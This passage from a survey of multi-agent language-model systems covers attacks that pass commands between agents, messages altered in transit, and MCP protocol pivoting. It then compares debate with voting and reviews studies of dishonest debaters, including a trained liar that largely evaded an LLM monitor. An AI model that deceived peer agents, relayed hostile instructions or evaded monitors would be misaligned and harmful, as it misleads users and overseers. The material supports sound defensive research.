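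Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people or documents, but their design allows another explanation. The direct and document attacks wrapped the command in crude, insistent wording that a model might recognise as manipulation. The first agent in the team dropped this wording and passed on only the command, so the second agent saw fewer signs of manipulation. The second agent's instructions also told it to expect requests from other agents. A test in which a user sends the bare command would help distinguish these explanations.

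The team was safer in one of these experiments, in which Lupinacci and colleagues gave three of the models a tool that could only test a network connection. The direct and document attacks still succeeded by attaching the malicious command to the network address. The peer attack failed because the second agent extracted only the address from the message. When they replaced this tool with a file-search program that can also run commands, the peer attack succeeded with all three models. A narrow tool therefore helps only if none of its options give the attacker wider powers.

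More recent models still have the underlying weakness. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports a July 2026 test in which untrusted software files led coding agents to run harmful code. The agents ran on models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but they were single agents, not teams.

### Messages altered in transit

In all of the attacks above, the agents themselves pass on the attacker's text. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead considered an attacker who changes messages as they travel between agents. This attack, which they call Agent-in-the-Middle, applies mainly to teams whose agents run on different servers, since the attacker needs access to the connection between them.

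The attacker in their experiments controls only the messages that reach one victim agent. The attacker knows the team's task but not its topology or its models, and cannot alter any agent, tool or other connection. A separate language model reads each intercepted message and writes new instructions for the victim. At exchange $t$, the instruction is

$$I^t = A^{ad}(I^{t-1}, M^t, G)$$

where $A^{ad}$ is the attacker's model, $I^{t-1}$ its previous instruction, $M^t$ the newly intercepted messages and $G$ the attacker's goal. By comparing the new messages with its last instruction, the attacker's model can judge whether the victim is cooperating and change its approach.

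He et al. tested teams of three or more agents on exam questions and programming problems, using GPT-4o by default. The attacker tried either to make the team refuse its task or to change its output in a specific way, such as adding a function that scans the names of the user's files. The attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time in every main test. Chains were usually the most vulnerable, with attack success rates of 77% to 99%, because each agent receives messages only from the one before it.

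In a mesh, other agents could notice and dispute a wrong exam answer, and the attack succeeded 44% to 73% of the time. Inserting the extra function into a program still succeeded 92% to 96% of the time, probably because the program still solved its problem and the other agents had no reason to object. Attacks were also much more successful against a later speaker. In an AutoGen mesh answering biology questions, altering messages to the second speaker succeeded 43.9% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the third and last speaker.

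Of the two software companies from the previous section, MetaGPT was more vulnerable. The attack succeeded there more than 75% of the time, whichever of the four tested roles received the altered messages. In ChatDev, it succeeded 45% to 69% of the time through the chief technology officer and the programmer, who both take part in writing the code, but never through the chief executive or the chief product officer. He et al. attribute the attack's failure through those two roles to ChatDev's design, which specifies each phase's goal and output as well as the agents' roles. Restricting what a phase can produce seems to protect later phases from interference in that phase, but not from interference in the coding itself.

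Digital signatures would let an agent detect a message altered in transit, but they would not stop a false error report, because the reader agent would send it unaltered and sign it like any other message. He and colleagues did not test defences, and they used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so their rates are a poor guide to current systems.

### Reports from deployed systems

In October 2026, news outlets described weaknesses that Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, had found in deployed systems. Infobae names the bank JPMorgan Chase, the security company Rapid7, the database company Weaviate and French government bodies among the affected organisations. Many of the weaknesses involve the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools and databases. In a June 2026 draft, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations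 in AI Agent Systems*, Mohiuddin points out that the MCP specification contains no binding security requirements.

He calls this attack "protocol pivoting." An instruction enters through one system, an agent passes it on as a routine task, and a second system acts on it because it trusts that agent, though it might have rejected the same request from an outsider. This can let an attacker reach services inside a company's network that are not accessible from the internet.

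The most serious published flaw was in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases and received a severity score of 8 out of 10. The tool could follow a redirect from an approved web address to an internal one without properly checking the destination. Google fixed this by restricting the addresses the tool can contact. A flaw in a Rapid7 tool scored only 2.7, and Rapid7 fixed it in September. These scores rate the individual flaws, not the chance that an attack will pass through several agents. Mohiuddin's June draft also describes a scanner for such flaws. It had worked on purpose-built test servers, but he had not yet validated it on systems in real use.

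Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026). He has a point, and Trail of Bits also calls control-flow hijacking a variant of prompt injection. The Google flaw is also an ordinary web security problem that checking network addresses can fix, whichever agent sends the request. The agents matter because they extend the attacker's reach from a program that reads outside content to a tool inside the network. Mohiuddin's findings are therefore better evidence that real organisations have such connections than that the attack is new.

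### Fixing the permitted calls in advance

One defence is to ask another language model whether each message between agents fits the user's request. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* that attacks could evade such defences even when an advanced model did the checking. They say this is because it is hard to define precisely what it means for a step to fit the user's goal, and because the checker sees only part of what the team is doing.

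Their alternative, ControlValve, restricts which calls agents can make instead of judging whether messages seem trustworthy. It borrows from control-flow integrity, a software protection that determines in advance which jumps a program may make between its parts and blocks all others. ControlValve generates a graph of the permitted calls between agents and checks every call against it during the run. It also generates rules for each call, so permission to call an agent for one purpose does not automatically extend to another.

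For example, if a user asks for a summary of a web page, the graph might allow the orchestrator to call the reader and then return an answer. A false error on the page could still mislead the orchestrator into trying to call the coder, but the system would block that call whether or not anyone recognised the error as false.

The upgrade to a new software library is harder to protect because the task needs the coder, so the graph must allow the orchestrator to call the coder. The rules for that call then have to provide the protection, perhaps by letting the coder edit the company's files but not run a script from the internet. Fixing the order in which agents act is not enough by itself. In AutoGen's Round Robin, the agents always took turns in the same sequence, yet the web attack succeeded in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. The agent that runs code was already in the sequence,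 so the attacker only had to influence what it did on its turn.

This protection removes some of the flexibility that leads developers to use an orchestrator. If the new library really needs a setup script, a rule against downloaded scripts blocks legitimate work until a person makes an exception. If the rule allows such scripts, the attacker can use one again. Jha and colleagues argue that safety and functionality fundamentally conflict in these systems, because an orchestrator that can respond freely to unexpected errors can also respond to fake ones.

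The drawback should be small when a developer can foresee the steps of a job. For many such jobs, Trail of Bits recommends a fixed workflow in which agents make only a few decisions, and questions whether the developer needs a team at all. The drawback is greater for open-ended work, where the right agent to call next depends on what the others have just found.

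## Debate between model instances to improve answers

The attacks in the previous section worked because one agent's message changed what another agent did. Multi-agent debate uses the same influence to improve answers. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version that much of the later work builds on.

### How a debate runs

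1. Each agent answers the question on its own and explains its reasoning.
2. The system copies the other agents' answers and reasoning into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer.
3. Each agent compares the solutions and writes a new one. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat for several rounds.
4. By the last round the agents usually agree. If they don't, the system takes the most common answer.

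In one debate published by Du and colleagues, two agents calculate $4+23\times6+24-24\times12$. The first answers −244 without showing its working. The second does the multiplications first, gets 138 and 288, and correctly answers −122. In the next round, each agent reads the other's response. The first repeats the second's working and changes its answer to −122, while the second keeps its answer.

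*AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed a different kind of debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge so that people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

### The gains of 2023

Du and colleagues used GPT-3.5, mainly with three agents and two rounds. They compared debate against a single agent and against a single agent that criticised its own first answer. On three of the six tasks, they also compared it against a majority vote among agents that never read one another's answers.

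| Task | Single agent | Self-criticism | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums with six numbers | 67.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Choosing a chess move (engine score) | 91.4 | 102.1 | 102.2 | 122.9 |
| Biographies of computer scientists | 66.0% | 68.3% | not tested | 73.8% |
| Exam questions from many subjects (MMLU) | 63.9% | 57.7% | not tested | 71.1% |
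| Finding a legal chess move | 29.3% | 38.8% | not tested | 45.2% |

Debate scored highest on every task. On the arithmetic problems, accuracy rose with more agents, and with more rounds up to about four. Prompts that encouraged agents to stick to their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers.

Debate's lead over voting is less impressive. It was large only on arithmetic. On GSM8K, it was four problems out of 100, about the size of the statistical error. Du and colleagues left voting out of the other three tasks because the responses were hard to compare, but MMLU is multiple choice, so they could easily have counted votes there. Debate also had the advantage of more computation, since three agents that each answer and then revise make at least six calls to the model, while a vote among three agents takes three.

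### Why several agents might beat one

Part of the benefit of using several agents comes from errors cancelling out. Suppose five agents answer a yes/no question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

$$\binom{5}{3}0.7^3\,0.3^2+\binom{5}{4}0.7^4\,0.3+0.7^5 = 0.309+0.360+0.168 = 0.837$$

If five agents are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority vote is right 83.7% of the time. If four of the agents copy the fifth, the vote is right only 70% of the time. The same is true if just three of them always give the same answer, because those three form a majority. Voting can also reduce accuracy when the agents are usually wrong. If five independent agents are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 31.7% of the time.

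Agents that run on the same model are never fully independent, but a model often makes different mistakes when it answers the same question several times. A method called self-consistency uses this by sampling several lines of reasoning from one model and choosing the most common answer, with no discussion between instances.

In a debate, agents criticize each other's answers and can reach one that none of them gave at first, whereas a vote can only pick from the answers already given. Du and colleagues give the example of a 200 GB download at 2 GB a minute. At 40%, the computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and the download begins again from zero. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes and Google's Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's answer, ChatGPT counted 40 minutes for the lost part, 20 for the restart and 100 for the full download, and reached the correct total of 160.

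In another of their examples, debate replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The agents had to find the true size of a concert audience that someone had overstated by 20% when reporting it as 48. One agent correctly solved $1.2x=48$ and got 40. The other took 20% off 48 and got 38.4. After reading this, the first agent abandoned its answer, and the two agreed on 38 because an audience cannot include a fraction of a person. Du and colleagues observed that agents would confidently affirm a wrong consensus like this one. Debate is worth the extra computation only if it corrects more answers than it spoils, and by a wide enough margin to beat a simple vote.

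### Debate against cheaper methods

*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) compared several kinds of debate with methods that use less computation on seven sets of questions, again using GPT-3.5. When each method used the best of the many settings tested, the procedure of Du and colleagues scored higher than self-consistency on two sets, the same on two and lower on three. Debate did no better on the sets that Smit and colleagues had chosen because they seemed to require reasoning. The best method overall was Medprompt, which combines worked examples, shuffled answer options and a vote, without debate.

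Debate results depended heavily on the settings. Smit and colleagues found that changing how strongly the prompts urged agents to agree could make a debate outperform every non-debate method they tested. But the best settings often differed between sets of questions, so a developer would have to tune them for each new task.

In a broader comparison, *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative result. They tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, or 36 benchmark-model combinations per method. They compared each method with a single agent whose prompt added the sentence "Let's think step by step". No debate method did significantly better than this agent in more than 20% of the combinations.

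Their results also suggest that earlier studies favoured debate so strongly because many compared it only with an agent that answered directly, which debate usually beat. With GPT-4o mini on MMLU, the direct answer scored 65.3%, the debate procedure of Du and colleagues 74.7%, step-by-step reasoning by one agent 80.7%, and self-consistency 82.1%. Part of this gap may come from the prompts, which did not tell the debaters to reason step by step. Adding that instruction improved their results. But on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, the harder of the two, GPT-4o mini did slightly better with debate than with step-by-step reasoning.

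Zhang and colleagues counted how often each method corrected a wrong direct answer and how often it made a correct one wrong. Some methods often did both, while others rarely did either. In one debate, three agents had to name the feeling of someone having fun. Two answered "pleasure" and one answered "laughter". After reading the others' answers and finding merit in them, all three changed their answers, so the majority moved from "pleasure" to "laughter" although no agent had offered new information.

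In the weakest of the five methods, an "angel" and a "devil" argue and another model judges. The devil is told to disagree, even when the angel is right. Models may also judge such arguments poorly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, but using more model judges did not significantly improve their accuracy as a group.

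### The argument that voting does the work

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured how much of debate's benefit comes from voting alone. They gave five agents seven sets of questions and recorded the majority answer before and after discussion. The table shows their averages for two-round debates in which every agent reads every other agent's responses. It also shows averages without the arithmetic questions, calculated from their results.

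| Model and questions | Single agent | Debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all seven sets | 72.0% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without arithmetic | 70.5% | 73.4% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all seven sets | 62.0% | 69.3% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without arithmetic | 60.2% | 67.2% | 69.7% |

Voting alone improved answers at least as much as debate in three of the four rows and almost as much in the other. Its lead with Qwen comes from the arithmetic questions, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. The two were nearly equal on the remaining questions, so these results are better evidence that debate is unnecessary than that it does harm. When Choi and colleagues repeated the test with three GPT-4 agents, one round of debate came within one percentage point of the vote on each of four sets.

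Whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how researchers extract the agents' final answers. On GSM8K, Choi and colleagues told agents to state the final answer in a fixed format, and voting beat debate by 94.0% to 88.7%. With Du and colleagues' extraction method, debate beat voting by 75.3% to 67.0%. That method sometimes marked correct answers as wrong because it failed to find them in the text. Some of the gains reported for debate may therefore come from answers that were easier to extract, not from better reasoning.

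Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent gives each possible answer a weight, and chooses an answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. When the agent reads a set of answers, it adds one unit of weight to an answer each time that answer appears. Let $s$ be the agent's total weight, $p$ the share on the correct answer, and $n$ the number of answers it reads, including its own. If the agents it reads are also right with probability $p$ on average, it expects to see $np$ correct answers, so its expected share after the exchange is

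$$E[p_{\text{new}}] = \frac{ps + np}{s+n} = p$$

For example, an agent might start with 7 of its 10 units on the correct answer. It reads five answers and can expect 3.5 of them to be correct, so its expected share becomes $10.5/15$, which is still 70%. In a particular debate, the share could rise to 80% if all five answers are correct or fall to 47% if none are. The share is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is always its present value.

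The exchange can even make the vote slightly less accurate. If all five agents in this example start with the same weights and read the same five answers, a yes/no vote is right 83.7% of the time before the exchange and 82.6% after it. Each agent is as accurate as before on average, but their errors are more alike because the same answers influenced them all.

The argument assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons given for them, so a careful proof carries no more weight than a confident mistake. But debate is supposed to work because good reasons persuade more than bad ones, and if they do, the expected share of correct answers rises. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that debate is useless, only that it helps to the extent that agents are better at recognising a correct argument than at following the majority.

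The equation also requires that an agent and the agents whose answers it reads are, on average, equally likely to be right. This is true of identical agents in a mesh, but it may not be true in a chain or when the agents use different models.

Choi and colleagues tested the prediction by tracking the five agents' average accuracy from round to round. They describe the results as essentially flat, but with Qwen on formal logic, accuracy fell from 49.4% in round 1 to 40.5% in round 5. Round 1 also appears to come after the first exchange, so the comparison leaves out the agents' initial answers. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent scored 81.4%, while the debaters averaged 54.0% in round 1. The first exchange therefore seems to have lowered accuracy substantially, which would not be expected of a martingale.

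Another experiment gave correct answers an advantage by making any agent that reached one keep it for the rest of the debate. On formal logic, this raised the score of a five-round debate from 50.0% to 68.3%. The method is impractical because it requires knowing the answer in advance. Using the majority answer as a substitute, for instance by letting agents who agreed with it keep their answers, raised Qwen's average to about 76%, which was better than ordinary debate but still slightly below the vote.

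### Different models and harder questions

Defenders of debate reply that most of these tests use copies of one model, which can add little to one another's answers, whereas different models may have different knowledge. Zhang and colleagues, despite their negative results, also argue for mixing models. They changed the debates so that each response came at random from either GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B. Under Du and colleagues' procedure, the mixed debates averaged 76.7% accuracy over the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o mini debating itself and 69.9% for Llama. Much of the improvement came from questions that only one of the two models could solve.

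Zhang and colleagues' results are good evidence that mixing models improves debate, but weaker evidence that a developer should use debate. In their results, GPT-4o mini alone, reasoning step by step, averages 77.0%, slightly more than the mixed debate. They also did not compare the mixed debate with a vote between the two models, and a vote could benefit from the same variety.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared the votes of three-agent groups before and after two rounds of debate, using GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the much weaker Mistral 7B. In groups that mixed models, debate lowered the vote's accuracy in 15 of 21 cases, though some of the changes were small. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell for every group, including those that used a single model. The largest drop was on MMLU, from 40.0% to 28.0%, in a group of one Llama and two Mistral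 agents. Wynn and colleagues found that agents often abandoned correct answers because they tended to agree rather than challenge a bad argument.

Debate did improve some mixed groups. With one agent of each model, it raised accuracy on MMLU from 57.8% to 63.4%. But GPT-4o mini scored 82.6% on its own, so using it without the other two would have been more accurate. Variety probably helps most when the models are about equally capable and make different mistakes. The models tested by Zhang and colleagues came closer to this.

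Another reply is that the questions are too easy to need discussion. Zhang and colleagues point out that many benchmark questions require a single piece of knowledge, such as how to calculate a shop's percentage markup on a television. Debate might be more useful where each agent has part of the knowledge needed. This is plausible, but they support it with selected examples, and debate showed no clear advantage on the harder reasoning questions used by Smit and colleagues.

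The agents' incentives may matter too. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents told to win an argument produce misleading messages, while agents told to reach consensus suppress useful disagreements. The paper's alternative is to have agents share truthful information towards a common goal. With pairs of different models, this method consistently beat earlier forms of debate on tasks such as finding errors, though that is a lower standard than beating a vote.

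Work from 2026 shows that tests of debate have been narrow, but it has not overturned the case for voting. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, finds that most researchers use the same design: a fixed mesh, messages passed on word for word, short memory and a final vote. They adopted it by convention, without systematically comparing it with alternatives. The poor results may therefore reflect this design more than discussion in general. However, *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) finds that debate between open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) beat voting only slightly on average, because its successes and failures largely cancelled out.

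If debate helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system could use it only where it is likely to help. *iMAD* (2025) proposes this, partly because most debate systems use three to five times as many tokens as a single agent. The questions where debate would help are hard to identify. *Statistical Scouting* tried using three agents' initial votes, which identified questions where debate was safe but not those where it was useful.

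A developer who wants better answers to questions with a single correct answer should start with voting and use debate only if it does better on the same questions at the same cost. Voting is also safer because the agents never read one another's messages, so a dishonest agent can cast a wrong vote but cannot persuade the others to change theirs.

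## What one dishonest debater can do

In the earlier example of five independent agents, each right 70% of the time on a yes/no question, the majority was right 83.7% of the time. If one of the five always gives the wrong answer, the majority is right only when at least three of the four honest agents are:

$$\binom{4}{3}0.7^3\,0.3+0.7^4 = 0.412+0.240 = 0.652$$

A single dishonest vote therefore lowers the group's accuracy to 65.2%. In a debate, the same agent can also argue for its answer and persuade honest agents to change their votes.

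### Debates with a planted liar

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) had three copies of one model debate, using the procedure of Du and colleagues. They gave one copy, the liar, a wrong answer, told it to convince the others, and reminded it in every round to keep to that answer. Each debate had two rounds of revision. They used 100 questions each from MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and Scalr (Supreme Court cases), with five repetitions.

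One question was why C and C++ programs are prone to buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data. Both honest agents, running on GPT-3.5, correctly blamed standard functions that don't check text length. The liar blamed a missing "storage check in the external memory". After reading this, one honest agent switched because the liar's answer seemed to cover more. The other kept its answer for a round and then switched too.

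The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the majority vote before discussion and after the last round, including the dishonest debater's vote both times.

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA | Scalr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.2 → 21.6 | 55.6 → 26.0 | 43.2 → 23.2 | 43.6 → 21.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.0 → 24.8 | 44.2 → 18.8 | 34.2 → 11.0 | 33.4 → 19.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 41.6 → 32.4 | 59.0 → 35.8 | 28.6 → 16.8 | 33.0 → 23.6 |
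| Yi 1.5 9B | 47.8 → 31.2 | 55.0 → 46.4 | 29.6 → 20.6 | 43.0 → 32.4 |
| GPT-4o | 57.4 → 60.0 | 81.0 → 75.0 | 70.5 → 64.9 | 58.1 → 66.9 |

With the first four models, discussion made the vote less accurate on every set of questions. The average share of the other agents that gave the same answer as the liar rose every time. With GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, it rose from 22.7% to 62.8%.

When the honest agents were GPT-4o, their agreement with the liar fell on all four sets. But the liar was also GPT-4o, and it was bad at lying. On MMLU, it gave the correct answer despite its instructions 33% of the time in the first round and 16% in the last. The honest agents' accuracy barely changed, going from 85.0% to 83.5%. The test can't be used to tell whether they were hard to persuade or the liar was unconvincing.

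The dishonest debater did more damage when its arguments were more persuasive. In another test on TruthfulQA, it wrote several arguments in each round and a second model picked the most persuasive. GPT-3.5's loss of accuracy over the debate grew from 25.6 to 32.4 percentage points, and GPT-4o went from gaining 2.6 points to losing 5.0.

Amayuelas and colleagues extended debates on TruthfulQA to as many as nine rounds, but honest agents that had adopted the wrong answer did not switch back. Larger groups, of up to six agents, were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell by a similar amount from round to round.

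### Why discussion can cost more than the vote

The liar in the five-agent example often needs to persuade only one other agent. On 41.2% of questions, exactly three of the four honest agents are right, so the majority becomes wrong if one of them changes its answer. Suppose the liar talks each correct agent out of its answer one time in five and never corrects a mistaken one. Each honest agent is then right 56% of the time instead of 70%, and the majority vote is right only 40.7% of the time. The liar's own vote lowers the group's accuracy by 18.5 points, and its arguments lower it by another 24.5.

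Even a liar with no talent for argument gains from repetition. In the model of debate by Choi and colleagues, agents simply count the answers they read, and without a liar their expected accuracy stays the same. If one of the $n$ answers is always wrong, an honest agent with total weight $s$ and share $p$ on the correct answer can expect

$$E[p_{\text{new}}] = \frac{ps+(n-1)p}{s+n} = p\left(1-\frac{1}{s+n}\right)$$

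With $s=10$ and $n=5$, the share falls from 70% to 65.3% after one exchange, 62.1% after two and 59.6% after three. Further rounds keep lowering it, which fits the finding that longer debates did not help.

Real agents also weigh arguments, and they often do it badly. *SLMJury* (2026) had small models judge answers and then debate their verdicts. Among three Qwen3-4B agents with no liar present, wrong reasoning swayed a correct agent in 35–40% of the cases where they initially disagreed. When all three started out correct, they stayed correct. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) similarly found that agents who began in a correct majority ended up correct more than 97% of the time. A liar therefore probably has its best chance when the honest agents already disagree.

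Researchers have also used debate to draw harmful content out of models, as Hagag and colleagues note.

### Newer models and trained liars

In 2024, the dishonest debater was guided only by a prompt. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead trained one to persuade a particular group, using records of how its members had responded in earlier debates. The dishonest debater ran on Qwen3-4B, a smaller model than the Qwen3.5-9B used for its three honest opponents. It lowered the group's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 69% to 25%, while the strongest earlier attack lowered it to 43%.

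Ju and colleagues counted only the honest agents' votes, so the whole loss came from the liar persuading them. A language model monitoring the debates flagged the trained liar in only 13% of them, compared with 59% for the earlier attack. The trained liar also worked against other models and larger groups without retraining.

Debaters that are simply prompted to lie have had mixed results against newer models. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) measured how often at least one honest agent ended up wrong on questions that all the honest agents had first answered correctly. On hard mathematics problems, a liar running on the same model as the honest agents raised this rate from 13.6% to 30.8% for Llama 3.1 70B, but only from 8.7% to 9.1% for GPT-4.1. On SciBench, a set of science problems, GPT-4.1's rate rose from 0.4% to 7.3%.

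GPT-4.1 therefore resisted the liars less well on science problems than on mathematics problems. These liars were also fairly easy to refute, since they defended a wrong number in a calculation that the other agents could check. Nilayam and colleagues did not test lies that are harder to check, or several liars working together.

### The one-third limit

Computer scientists studied how groups of computers can cope with dishonest members long before language models existed. Byzantine fault tolerance lets a group agree on a value even if some members fail or lie, for instance by sending different values to different members. The classical guarantee holds only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty.

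Suppose that up to $f$ of $n$ computers are faulty and may never reply. A computer making a decision can wait for only $n-f$ replies. The missing replies may be from honest computers that are merely slow, so up to $f$ of the replies received could be false. That could leave as few as $n-2f$ honest replies, which outnumber the false ones only if $n-2f>f$, or $n>3f$. Yang and colleagues give the example of three malicious agents among seven, which is over the limit because a third of seven is about 2.3.

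One liar among five is within the limit, yet the vote in the example still falls to 65.2%. The classical guarantee is only that the honest members will agree, whether or not they are right. If all four make the same mistake, a fault-tolerant system will reliably settle on it.

Persuasion also makes the number of faulty members hard to determine in advance. An honest computer follows its program whatever the others send, but an honest language model may adopt the liar's answer and repeat it with arguments of its own. If one agent in the group of five does this, two agents are promoting the wrong answer, which is more than a third of the group. Hagag and colleagues similarly argue that classical guarantees may not transfer to agents that exchange free-form text, because those guarantees assume messages with fixed meanings.

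Several agents can also fail from a common cause. If five agents use the same retriever, the component that fetches documents for a model, one poisoned document can mislead all of them. It would then be wrong to assume that at most one of the five is faulty, even though none is dishonest.

### True reports that lead to a false belief

The shared material need not contain a false statement. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built an attack from posts on Twitter (now X) about six news events, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting and the Germanwings crash. They used only posts labelled as true or as not rumours in an existing collection of rumours. The attacker aimed to make other agents believe a false story about the same event.

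A writer agent drafted a suggestive account from the true posts, an editor agent cut it into fragments and ordered them, and a director agent judged whether the result would mislead a reader without stating anything false. Fake accounts then published the fragments. Analyst agents outside the plot read the public feed and reported what had happened. The attack succeeded when an analyst inferred a connection between events that no single post had claimed.

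Hu and colleagues tested analysts running on 14 models. On average, the attack succeeded 74.4% of the time with proprietary models and 70.6% with open-weight ones. Claude 3 Haiku was the most vulnerable at 91.5%, and Claude 4.5 Haiku the least at 42.4%. The order of the fragments mattered less than the paper's comparison to film editing suggests. In a test on the Charlie Hebdo posts, removing the editor lowered the success rate from 77.0% to 69.7%. Having a team of agents helped the attacker more in this test, since giving the whole job to a single agent lowered the rate to 26.8%.

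Hu and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning makes models easier to deceive. Asking two models to reason step by step raised the dishonest debater's success rate by 3.1 and 4.7 points. But GPT-4.1 was deceived less often than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and nano, so greater capability doesn't always increase the risk.

Even when a majority vote or an AI judge combined several analysts' reports, it usually accepted the false story, with deception rates above 60% overall. The analysts had not debated, so none of them had persuaded the others. They had all read the same manipulated feed, and a vote counted their shared error several times.

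Retrieved documents create a similar weakness in debates. Yang and colleagues list debates that use retrieved documents among the systems where pieces of text that look acceptable separately can do harm together. *Debate to Deceive* (2026) examines how attackers can poison fact-checking through debate. It treats the debate as a contest where agents work out their opponents' tendencies and adapt their rhetoric.

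Genuine documents can help a liar too. When Amayuelas and colleagues gave a GPT-4o liar web text relevant to each TruthfulQA question, agreement with the liar rose by 2.5 points over the debate, whereas it had fallen by 10.4 points without the text. The accuracy of the group's vote still rose by 0.5 points with the text, so the text made the liar more persuasive without making the group less accurate.

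### How much the defences recover

The simplest defence is to warn the honest agents that others might be trying to mislead them. Amayuelas and colleagues found that this improved accuracy for most models but not all, and they judged it insufficient.

Voting before the discussion helps more. Amayuelas and colleagues did not propose it as a defence, but their results show how well it would have worked. For the four weaker models, the vote before discussion was on average 17 points more accurate than the vote after it. For GPT-4o the two were about equal. An early vote removes the influence of the liar's arguments but still counts its vote, so in the five-agent example it would keep accuracy at 65.2%, below the original 83.7%. Skipping the discussion loses little accuracy, since debate seldom beats voting by much even when everyone is honest.

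Replacing an honest agent with a different model also seems to help. Nilayam and colleagues kept the liar in the Llama group but replaced one of the two honest Llama agents with GPT-OSS-120B. The share of initially correct questions on which an honest agent ended up wrong dropped from 30.8% to 6.1%. For GPT-4.1, the same change lowered the rate from 9.1% to 5.4% in mathematics and from 7.3% to 2.6% in science. These rates measure how often honest agents lose correct answers, not the group's overall accuracy. They also include the new agent, which is much better at mathematics than Llama, so part of the improvement comes from having a stronger member.

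A later paper by the same group, *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, supports this explanation. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) tested nine pairings in which two copies of one model debated with a different model. When the added model was more accurate than the two copies, their accuracy after one exchange with it averaged 9.6 points higher than in a debate among three copies of the same model. When it was less accurate, they gained only 0.5 points. The gain depended on how much better the added model was and how readily the two copies accepted its correct answers.

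That readiness becomes a weakness if the added model is dishonest. In the pairings with a stronger newcomer, a dishonest version lowered accuracy by 4.8 points. A developer who adds a stronger model to guard against one liar may therefore give the next liar more influence. In the five settings with a full comparison, the group's vote never beat the best accuracy of its most influential member, so that model alone would have been at least as accurate.

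How likely must a new member be to turn dishonest before adding it becomes a bad bet? In their earlier paper, Nilayam and colleagues put the figure for the Llama group at about 98%, but they based it on the share of changed answers that ended up wrong. That share was already 89% in the group without a newcomer, so a liar could hardly make it worse. The accuracy of the Llama agents after the last round gives a more cautious estimate. It was 42% without the newcomer, 71% with an honest one and 22% with a dishonest one. If $q$ is the chance that the newcomer is dishonest, adding it pays only when

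$$71(1-q)+22q > 42, \quad\text{or}\quad q < 0.59$$

Other systems give more weight to trusted agents, such as those with a good record. In the five-agent example, ignoring the agent that is always wrong and settling ties by a coin toss would raise the vote's accuracy from 65.2% to 78.4%. That is a best case, because a careful liar could answer honestly until an important question came up. Ju and colleagues found that their trained liar still worked against existing defences based on fault tolerance.

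Checking answers against evidence helps only if the attacker does not control the evidence. The AI judge in *Lying with Truths* could read the original posts as well as the analysts' reports, but it did only modestly better than the majority vote. The posts were true, so confirming each one would not have exposed the false connection between them. Running a program or recalculating a sum gives the group information that doesn't depend on what its members have read.

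Ju and colleagues had more success with training. They collected debates in which the liar attacked the honest agents, then trained those agents to prefer the answers they would have given without the attack. This largely removed the effect of both their own liar and the strongest earlier one. However, the training rewards agents for keeping their original answer whether or not it was right. A developer who uses this defence should also check that the agents still change their answers when another agent corrects a mistake.

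## Agents that play games with and against one another

The dishonest debaters in the previous section lied because researchers had instructed or trained them to. In many games, by contrast, players have a reason to mislead one another because a successful bluff can win the game. Games also have fixed rules and a score, so researchers can compare what a player said with what it did and check whether the deception helped it win. *Lies We Can See* (2026) makes this argument about hidden-role games, in which some players secretly belong to an opposing team.

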